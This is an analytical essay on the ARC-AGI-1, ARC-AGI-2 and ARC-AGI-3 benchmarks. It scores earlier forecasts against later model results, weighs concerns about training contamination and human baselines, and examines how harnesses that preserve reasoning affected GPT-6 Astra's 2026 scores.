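Given these results, several objections to the o3 score no longer hold. High performance on ARC-AGI-1 no longer costs thousands of dollars a task. A model can now achieve it for $0.52 a task, about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* still puts the effort of frontier models at 20 to 40 times that of a person, so the efficiency objection still applies to effort, though not to price. Few tasks, easy or hard, remain unsolved. The evidence also no longer depends on a model that the public could not use, or on one lucky run.

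However, the objection about training data has grown stronger. Developers have had almost two more years in which ARC material could enter their models. *PotARCin* notes that Anthropic reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and says other frontier models have probably had similar exposure.

### The exception for millions of puzzles

Before o3 was announced, Chollet had made an exception to his forecast for scores that came from training on millions of ARC-like puzzles. Later in the interview with Patel, he called such training cheating. He accepted letting a model write and run code, and some training to teach it the basic concepts, but said "surely you don't need tens of millions of tasks to do this". He had already discounted the score of Jack Cole's system for the same reason, as it reached about 35% after training on millions of generated ARC-like tasks.

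On the available evidence, the exception does not cover o3-preview. The training OpenAI disclosed used 300 tasks, far fewer than a million. OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to rule out undisclosed training on generated puzzles, but no evidence of this has appeared. Chollet did not invoke the exception. In December 2024 he called o3 "a system capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before". The ARC Prize Foundation, which he helped found, kept to that view in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced its third benchmark. It credits o1 and o3 as the first systems based on language models to show real signs of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

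The Foundation takes a different view of more recent models. The same paper describes how a developer could ask a model to generate ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating the cycle over millions of tasks. Little in a private test set of similar puzzles would be new to a model trained this way. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

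There is little published evidence that models were trained on millions of generated puzzles. While solving a task, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's standard colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. This is good evidence that the model had learned about ARC during training, but poor evidence that it had trained on millions of generated puzzles, because it could have picked up the colours from public software and web pages about the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged in January 2026 that they could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

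The exception may therefore apply to some of the models that score 98%, but nobody outside the companies knows which ones or to what degree. If it does, their scores are weaker evidence that they can handle novelty than they seem. It would not change o3-preview's 2024 result.

### High scores and grasping the rule

Mitchell cared less about the score than about whether o3 had found the general ideas the puzzles were meant to test. She recalled a neural network that had become very good at the video game Breakout. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed, which suggested that it had never learned what a paddle was. She proposed testing ARC solvers on variations of tasks they had solved.

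*PotARCin*, from Mitchell's own group, does roughly that. For each task, a model must write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs obey it, invent a valid pair, repair a corrupted pair, and find an input that would lead to a given output. For the invented task in the first section, that last test would show the model a grid with cells at rest on the bottom row and ask for a grid that would produce it after a turn and a drop. Five leading models drew the correct grid on 63% to 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade tasks, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell conclude that ARC-AGI-1 should not count as fully solved.

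Part of that gap is expected from repeated testing, since a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and his co-authors checked for this on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had once passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with a typical test repeated five times. On those tasks, much of the failure was therefore ordinary unreliability, and a smaller part was due to the change of question. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. No group of people took all five tests, so nobody knows how large the human gap would be.

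Better evidence of a real lapse in understanding comes from cases where a model wrote a correct program for a task's rule and then answered another question about the same task wrongly. On ARC-AGI-1, only 21% of those wrong answers agreed with the model's own program, so the models had mostly failed to follow a rule they had stated correctly. That supports Mitchell's doubts about what the scores mean, but it has no bearing on the forecasts, which were about whether models would reach those scores.

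### Scoring the forecasts

Chollet's forecast failed as worded. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but six months later o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks, in a run his organization verified.

The best defence of Chollet's prediction is that o3 was not the kind of system he meant. Willison was unsure whether it still qualified as a language model, and Mitchell preferred to call it a system that incorporates one. But in the June interview, Chollet used the term broadly enough to include o3. He described Cole's work as a branch of "LLM approaches" even though Cole's system retrained itself on every puzzle, which is at least as far from plain text prediction as writing a long chain of thought.

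A narrower defence is that the prediction covered only publicly available models. Patel had asked about the biggest model "we have in a year", and with less than two months of that year left, the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested had scored 53%. But Chollet spoke only of what "we're going to see", without limiting his answer to publicly available models.

How much the failed prediction should count against Chollet depends on how confident he was. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. If "pretty skeptical" meant 10%, his score would be 0.81, and if it meant 30%, it would be 0.49. A forecaster who had no idea and said 50% would get 0.25. Chollet gave no number and hedged immediately, so he leaned the wrong way on a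 question he treated as open, a much smaller error than a flat denial would have been.

Knoop's expectation that nobody would win the 85% prize in 2024 was **borne out**, since the best competition entry reached about 55%. His belief that ARC would "take years to solve" is **too vague to score**. If a closed commercial model at any price counts, one reached 85% in six months. If he meant winning the prize, which required open code and tightly limited computing, the prediction can't be tested on ARC-AGI-1, because the organizers moved the competition to ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 before anyone had won.

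## ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 to the present

When ARC Prize published o3's scores in December 2024, Chollet wrote that early data suggested the next test, ARC-AGI-2, would still challenge o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute". He thought a smart person could score over 95% with no training. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025.

### Harder puzzles in the same format

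ARC-AGI-2 tasks look like ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but they use a different kind of rule, and ARC Prize selected them differently.

The old test was vulnerable to brute-force search. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved only 20% of the private tasks, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries together solved 49%, mostly with variations of brute-force program search. The new evaluation sets exclude every task that any of those entries had solved (ARC Prize, 2025).

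The new tasks also take more steps of reasoning. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks required only one transformation, such as objects falling. An ARC-AGI-2 task may apply several rules that affect each other, or place objects one after another so that each position depends on the one before. In another kind of task, shapes stack on the left or the right according to the colour of their outline.

Task e3721c99 shows a further kind, in which symbols have a meaning that holds only within the puzzle. Its grids contain coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, which serve as a key. Each of the other shapes must take the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. If the key has a red rectangle with one hole and a blue one with two, a shape with two holes turns blue. As a program, the rule is roughly:

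```
for each rectangle in the key:  colour_for[its number of holes] = its colour
for each other shape:           recolour it with colour_for[its number of holes]
```

No combination of the six operations in the DSL invented in the first section can do this, because the program has to build a lookup table from the grid and then use it. ARC Prize found that the reasoning models of early 2025 tried symmetry and mirroring on such tasks and identified which elements belonged together, but never assigned meanings to the symbols.

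Scores on the semi-private tasks collapsed for every kind of system:

| System, spring 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o1-pro, low effort | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| icecuber (program search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.5 (plain language model) | 10.3% | 0.0% |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so all four were effectively at zero. GPT-4.5's result adds to the evidence that plain language models fail on new puzzles. But simple program search did no better, as one would expect after ARC Prize removed the puzzles such methods could solve, so the drop in scores gave no reason to prefer search to language models.

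### Average test-takers and smart people

ARC Prize tested its candidate puzzles on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and were paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, including attempts at many puzzles that ARC Prize later rejected. On the puzzles it kept, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task. Both of these figures may include the easier training tasks. The launch announcement lists 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for a "human panel", because each task had been solved by at least two people.

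The 100% follows from how ARC Prize chose the tasks and is not any one person's score. If nine people each had an independent 60% chance of solving any given task, at least two would solve it 99.6% of the time, so the panel would score almost 100% even though each member averaged 60%. The two-solver rule also admits some quite hard puzzles. If only one person in five can solve a task, there is still a 56% chance that two or more of the nine will solve it.

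Chollet's forecast was about one able person working through the whole test, and the 60% average is weak evidence of how such a person would do. Accuracy varied considerably between test-takers. The study also counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, and participants had good reason to skip the hard ones because they had 90 minutes and were paid $5 per solution.

Able solvers can score far above the average. The announcement lists an average human score of 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, yet the two people who tried the private tasks solved nearly all of them. Someone equally able might well exceed 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but the study did not measure this. Its participants attempted an average of about 33 test grids each, whereas an evaluation set has 120 tasks. Chollet's claim about people is **too vague to score**, because he did not say how smart the person had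 to be.

### Scoring the forecast about o3

The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored far below 30%. At medium effort, it scored 3.0% in May 2025. At high effort, it returned too few answers in April for ARC Prize to score it. By June, ARC Prize listed it at 6.5% at high effort and the more expensive o3-pro at 4.9%.

None of these runs used "high compute" by the standard of December 2024, when o3-preview made 1,024 attempts at each task. Using the ARC-AGI-1 tasks carried over into the new test, ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% with 6 attempts per task and perhaps 15% to 20% with thousands of dollars' worth of computing per task. If anything, these estimates are probably too high, because they rest only on the older tasks, and ARC Prize wrote many of the newer ones after studying where reasoning models go wrong.

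On this evidence the forecast about o3 was **borne out**, but it was a safe one. Chollet was designing the benchmark himself, had seen early results and hedged with "potentially". He also named only o3, so no later model could prove him wrong. He took the expected result as a sign that people could still write puzzles that are easy for them and hard for the best AI, and in early 2025 they could. How long the new puzzles stayed hard for AI is a better test of his larger claim, that the ability language models lack would be hard to add.

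### From 3% to 95% in sixteen months

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 80% within a year of the benchmark's release in March 2025. By late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31%, as Chollet and colleagues reported that winter. Poetiq raised this to 54% by wrapping the model in a refinement loop, which proposes a solution, then repeatedly checks it against the examples and revises it. On 3 February 2026 ARC Prize announced a score of 72.9% for a system built by the independent researcher Johan Land. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the method and lists the scores of rival systems. Later that month Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

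| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| By 3 February 2026 | GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| 3 February 2026 | Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
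| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | – |

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls the model's cost per task negligible and says the charts for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 now look the same. Astra's 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table, so it is weaker evidence than a score ARC Prize has verified. On a set of 120 tasks, the gap between the two models is three tasks.

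Prices fell as scores rose. A preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45.1% at $77.16 a task, and the February version nearly doubled that score for less than a fifth of the price. Its price was also below the $17 a task that ARC Prize had spent on its human testers, although ARC Prize thinks people could do the work for $2 to $5.

These results count against the main finding of *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, which is that scores drop by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 whatever the method, because of fundamental limits on combining rules. In the survey's own figures, the best models dropped much less. Deep Think fell from 96% to 84.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 93.0% to 68.8%. The survey also states that leading models narrow the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more, yet Deep Think's cost per task less than doubled, from $7.17 to $13.62. By July 2026 the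 gap had almost closed, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit.

### What Land's search added

Land's system runs three commercial models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and uses extra computation on each puzzle. He did not train a model himself.

It first collects up to 29 independent answers. Eight come from prompts that give the grids as text, and ten from prompts that show them as a slightly distorted picture. For the other eleven, a model writes a program and the system runs it on the test grid. If the first eight answers to arrive mostly agree, the system stops to save money.

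Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each receives all the answers and the reasoning behind them, about 30,000 to 80,000 tokens in total, and picks a first and a second choice. A judge may also combine parts of several answers into a new grid. A first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one, and the two grids with the most points become the system's two attempts.

GPT-5.2 on its own is the natural baseline, since it supplied 21 of the 29 answers and all three judges. At its highest effort setting, it scored 52.9% for $1.90 a task. Land's search therefore added 20 percentage points at about 20 times the cost. Failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably wasted some of that money. In Land's own run on the public tasks, the system scored 76.1% for $19.69 a task.

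The source of the gain can be traced only in the public run, because ARC Prize keeps the records of the semi-private one. Of the 167 test grids in the public tasks, the collected answers included a correct one for 144, and the system solved 128. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved about 120. The judges' choices added seven grids, and their combined answers added one. Most of the improvement over a single model probably came from making many varied attempts.

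Among the 130 test grids for which the system collected all 29 answers, each method found correct answers that the other two missed. Pictures did so for six grids, programs for seven and text for two. On one puzzle that involved something like magnifying a small region, seven of the ten picture attempts succeeded, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the programs. This supports the earlier suspicion that some failures on ARC come from the way a model receives the grid.

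The judges sometimes chose a correct answer that only one attempt had produced. In one puzzle, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, and the judges still included the single correct grid in their choices. But for 17 test grids they passed over a correct answer. The examples in one of these puzzles showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. A few attempts handled the walls, but the judges dismissed them as outliers. Such cases come close to what Chollet means by novelty, since the solver has to extend a rule to something the examples never showed.

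Land also tried having a model write a hint before solving the puzzle, or work through prescribed steps. Both methods made the answers more alike and the results worse. Poetiq, by contrast, gained 23 points by revising answers repeatedly. Land did not compare independent attempts with repeated revision at equal cost.

At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize had shown three public puzzles that no leading reasoning model could solve. Nine months later, Land's system solved two of them completely. On the third, the puzzle with the key of holes, it missed one test grid even though its candidates included a correct answer.

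Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook it within weeks of the announcement, scoring 12 points higher at about a third of the price. Land had expected something like this, and wrote that better base models would probably narrow the gap between a combined system and its best single member.

### Did the laboratories train for the format?

Models may have become much better at new puzzles between 2025 and 2026, or their developers may have trained them on this type of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* cites the ARC colour codes in Deep Think's reasoning as evidence of such training, but they do not show how much the training helped.

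ARC-AGI-2's design leaves it open to such training. ARC Prize matched the public, semi-private and private sets so that a score on one would predict a score on the others. Keeping the test tasks secret stops a model from memorizing their answers, but developers can still train on generated puzzles, which should help more the more closely the sets match.

Land tuned his system on the public tasks, and it scored only about three points lower on the semi-private ones. Comparing these scores is the usual check for leaked answers, and the small gap suggests that the public score did not depend much on memorization. But the comparison can't rule out practice on similar puzzles, because a model that had practised on a million of them would also do about equally well on both sets.

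Such training has limits as an explanation. o3-preview had trained on 300 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but ARC Prize still put its score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4% with 6 attempts. The winners of the 2025 competition, working on a small budget, trained on hundreds of thousands of generated puzzles and reached only 24%. A far larger model that reasons at length might gain much more from the same puzzles, but nobody has published a test of this.

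*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concludes that higher scores within one version of ARC don't show whether a system reasons better or has benefited from contamination or tuning to the benchmark. It recommends checking how well a system's performance carries over from one version to the next. That was a good test in spring 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was new to every model. Developers have now had more than a year to train on its 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, so high scores on both versions no longer show that an ability has carried over.

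A commenter under Alberto's article made an extreme version of the objection, claiming that developers always beat these tests by building large sets of similar examples, so even a score of 100% would be irrelevant. That would apply to any score on any test, so it isn't evidence about these models in particular. The narrower version is reasonable, because leading models have very probably had some training on ARC-like puzzles, and the public evidence cannot show how many of their 90-odd points depend on it.

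### What a held-out test would have to show

*ARC-AGI-3* recommends that future private sets differ in kind from the public examples. To settle what the ARC-AGI-2 scores mean, someone would have to write new static puzzles after the models had finished training. The puzzles would have to use types of rules that the public tasks do not, and stay secret until every model had taken them once.

New puzzles might be harder, so the same people would have to take both sets under the same conditions. Suppose people average 60% on each set and a model scores 92% on ARC-AGI-2. If the model also scores about 92% on the new set, its ability extends beyond the puzzles it could have practised on, and the objection about training is much weaker. If it falls to 40% while people stay at 60%, much of its earlier score came from familiarity. If people's scores also fall, part of the model's drop is due to harder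 puzzles.

The designers would also have to change one thing at a time. Puzzles that use old types of rule on a new layout, such as hexagonal cells, would show whether a model depends on the look of ARC grids, while new types of rule on ordinary grids would show whether it depends on having practised particular transformations. The sets would also have to be large, because with 120 puzzles in each, a fall from 90% to 80% would be only just distinguishable from chance variation. Detecting a fall of five points would take more than 300 puzzles in each set.

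ARC-AGI-3 does not fill this gap, because its interactive games require exploration and planning as well as working out new rules. A model could do badly on them even if its ARC-AGI-2 score reflected a real ability to work out new rules.

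## ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 to the present

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March, every leading model scored below 1%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its earlier thinking the testing software let it keep.

### Games without instructions

Players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. People and models are told little beyond which actions are available, and the prompt for models opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

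At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds with one action, which can be a key press (at most five keys per game), an undo or a click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. As in the older tests, the games draw only on Core Knowledge, so the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also aimed for random play to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they tolerated some luck on the tutorials.

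ARC Prize also tried to make the games hard to train for. It published 25 and withheld 110, half semi-private and half fully private. In ARC-AGI-2 the public and hidden tasks were closely matched, but in ARC-AGI-3 the hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less. A laboratory could still train on thousands of games it invented with the same grid and controls.

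### Scoring by the number of actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level it completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline *h* by the model's number of actions *a* and squares the result:

```
level score = (h / a)²
```

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100% for the level, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. The score counts only moves that affect the game, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower it.

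In official testing, the 100-action run would score zero. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, here 50 actions. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

ARC Prize originally capped each level score at 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), it raised the cap to 115% on 14 April, which lets a very efficient level make up for a weaker one. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115%.)

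Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1/15 for level 1 to 5/15 for level 5, so a player who finishes only the first four levels cannot score above 10/15, or 66.7%. The weighting heavily penalizes players who get stuck early. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, completed level 1 of the seven-level game ka59 in 37 actions and got no further. It earned about 57% on that level but only 2.04% for the game, because level 1 carries 1/28 of the weight. The score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for the level.

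The total score is the average over all games, so very different performances can produce the same total. A model could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some levels efficiently and never finishing others.

### The people behind the baseline

The launch announcement gave people a score of 100%. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that a panel could solve every game, not that an average person did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Usually ten or more people tried each game for the first time, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. On the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

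The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With an even number of people, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. Until April, it used the second-best player's count. It switched to the median after noticing that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach.

People who got stuck don't affect the median, so on late levels the baseline comes from the more successful players. Only two of the 12 people who tried sp80 completed its last level, and the slower of the two sets the baseline there.

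In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. The criticism is partly fair, because the human figure reflects what at least two out of about ten people could finish, while the AI figure is the average efficiency of a single player. A comparable figure for one typical person would be well below 100% but still far above 1%, since people finished about two in five of their attempts at the public games.

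momom2 also argued that the scoring is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best human. That describes the original baseline better than the median that replaced it. Later models also scored 7.8%, 30% and 62.7%, so the scale can evidently register partial success.

### What went wrong in 160 runs

The first version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper, in March, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best model with 0.37%. The April revision rescored the models tested at launch, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini at 0.40%. The top score rose because the scoring rules changed, not because a better model was tested. Two newer models scored lower than Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 with 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.18%.

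ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models to find out why. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. Three kinds of mistake recurred.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

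The models also mistook the games for well-known ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, which is about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout. In other runs, models interpreted games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. A model would base its theory of the whole game on some visual resemblance, then waste actions testing rules that the game did not have.

Finally, a model could complete a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 cleared level 1 of ka59 using the wrong hypothesis that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing objects, but the model kept clicking on the targets. In ar25, it identified the mirrored movement on level 1 and the new rule on level 2, but then began to infer nonexistent rules about punching holes.

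ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tended to go wrong in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but had trouble committing to any. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This contrast is less certain than the other findings because GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the default test. ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking, which may have made it list more possibilities.

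Some models mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout and kept playing it that way after it failed to respond as expected, which is a good example of what Chollet calls program fetching. Leading models were still doing this in 2026, nearly two years after his interview with Patel. But the same recordings also show models making correct discoveries, such as the mirrored movement in ar25, in games whose designers had tried to make them unlike any existing game. The models could learn parts of a new game but had much more trouble combining those parts and using them later.

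### Harnesses made for the games

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's official leaderboard excludes harnesses built specifically for these games because ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the intelligence of the person who built the harness.

Its main evidence is a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University, which lets the model run Python code to search its record of past frames and actions. The researchers who built harnesses for this test worked on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the others. On a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

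*ARC-AGI-3* takes this as clear evidence that specially built harnesses do not carry over from games their makers have seen to games they have not. The example is weak support for that, because tr87 was not among the three games either, and the harness apparently worked almost perfectly on it but not at all on bp35. People also found bp35 harder, with two of 14 completing it, compared with six of 12 for tr87.

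The paper's other conclusion is better supported. Opus 4.6 could play at least one such game through the ordinary interface once it had a good way to consult its own history, so an inability to read the grid cannot explain all of its failures. However, the Python code may have done some of the reading.

By July 2026 custom systems had solved all the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one, Tycho, at 100% for a cost of $2,986. Scores on that leaderboard are self-reported, and a perfect score on the public games means little unless we know how the system got it. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves.

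### From under 1% to 99.9%

The scores of general-purpose models rose very quickly from July onwards:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% (old scoring) | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (new scoring) | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
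| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The result for Claude Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's page on that model, and those for Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are less reliable because they come from a scorecard that the user intenex quoted in a Hacker News comment when Astra came out.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model writes in its visible replies, but not its hidden reasoning. If a model works out in its hidden reasoning on turn 40 that a block slides until it hits a wall, but leaves this out of its notes, it has to work it out again on turn 41. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also condenses the earlier part of a long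 conversation, which is called compaction.

Keeping the reasoning made Astra cheaper and faster as well as more successful. Where it solved a game on both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in total on the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. It also became much less sensitive to how hard it had to think on each turn:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
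|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% is the best of six runs, but the others are close. Oddly, on the Standard harness Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. With low reasoning, some of that work would be hidden and then lost.

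Even with reasoning set to none, Astra can write notes and revise them over many turns of a game, so the 96.7% is not the score of a plain language model. The same is true of the scores from the reasoning-off runs on ARC-AGI-1.

### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison between models uses the same harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5 had in July and eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Claude Opus 5's 30.16% exaggerates the difference, because Astra could keep its reasoning and nobody has reported how Claude Opus 5 would score if it could too. intenex made the same complaint about the launch scorecard, which listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and estimated that the model would score about 30% on the harness Astra had used.

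The same estimate is a reason to doubt the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. If the harness alone produced the score, GPT-5.6 Sol should have come close to 100% with it too. On these figures, the model mattered more than the harness. Changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra adds about 55 points on one harness and 70 on the other, while changing the harness adds about 37 points to Astra's score.

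Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two further objections from researchers, that the high score relied on "heavy prompt optimization" and that rival developers cannot use the harness. ARC Prize's description does not support the claim about prompts, because the features it lists are preserved reasoning and compaction, and neither contains advice about the games. The objection about access is fairer, because the features are OpenAI's own and the result does not show how another company's model would do with them. ARC Prize has said it will report results on both harnesses from now on, which would allow proper comparisons if other companies offer similar features.

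It is less clear whether the Standard harness fairly tests what a model can learn. ARC Prize defends it as a minimal interface that treats every company alike, and believes that a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. The people who set the baseline had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they remembered their own thinking from one move to the next. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which they played.

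Lost reasoning may also explain some of the mistakes in the 160 failed runs, all of which predate the Provider Adapter results. A model that keeps losing part of its reasoning would likely fail to combine two discoveries or return to ideas it had already considered. ARC Prize has not rerun GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 with their reasoning preserved, so nobody knows how many of their mistakes came from losing it. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Astra did far better than they did on the Standard harness too.

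### Astra's actions compared with people's

At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline is a median, so a typical finisher would beat it on roughly half the levels. Astra was clearly more efficient than a typical finisher, but the comparison does not show that it was more efficient than the best players.

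The result is important because ARC-AGI-3 measures how much a player has to try before it succeeds. The older puzzles fixed the amount of experience and measured only success, so ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence. ARC Prize accepts that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" on the benchmark.

Counting actions favours a player who thinks for a long time before moving. People had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned $5 for each one they completed, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened. Astra could reason at length before every move without penalty. Its run at maximum effort cost about $315 per semi-private game, roughly 25 times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid people per attempt before bonuses. The action count also leaves out whatever Astra learned in training. Chollet's definition adjusts for earlier experience, but ARC Prize's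 analysis does not say whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to "remain a dividing line between humans and AI", and thought an AI that solved a game might still need substantially more exploration than a person. It found instead that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. If ARC Prize's later account of its expectation is accurate, the prediction **failed** within six months.

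### Chollet's forecast of saturation

In February 2026, Chollet expected ARC-AGI-3 to be saturated in "about one year", according to a post quoted by another commenter in the discussion with intenex. He said that leading models did very poorly with a minimal harness, but that scores would rise fast "if big labs start directly targeting the benchmark" as they had done with ARC-AGI-2. After Astra's release, according to the same discussion, he said that he had made a similar forecast when ARC-AGI-3 came out, and that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated.

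The verdict on the forecast depends on the harness. A score of 99.9% is saturation, but 62.7% is not, and Chollet's February post mentioned a minimal harness. If he meant saturation under that condition, the forecast is not yet due. However, he counted Astra's result himself, and the post did not clearly limit the forecast to one harness. The most reasonable verdict is **borne out**, about five months early. His qualification about targeting does not change this, because he presented it as something that would affect the speed, not as a strict condition.

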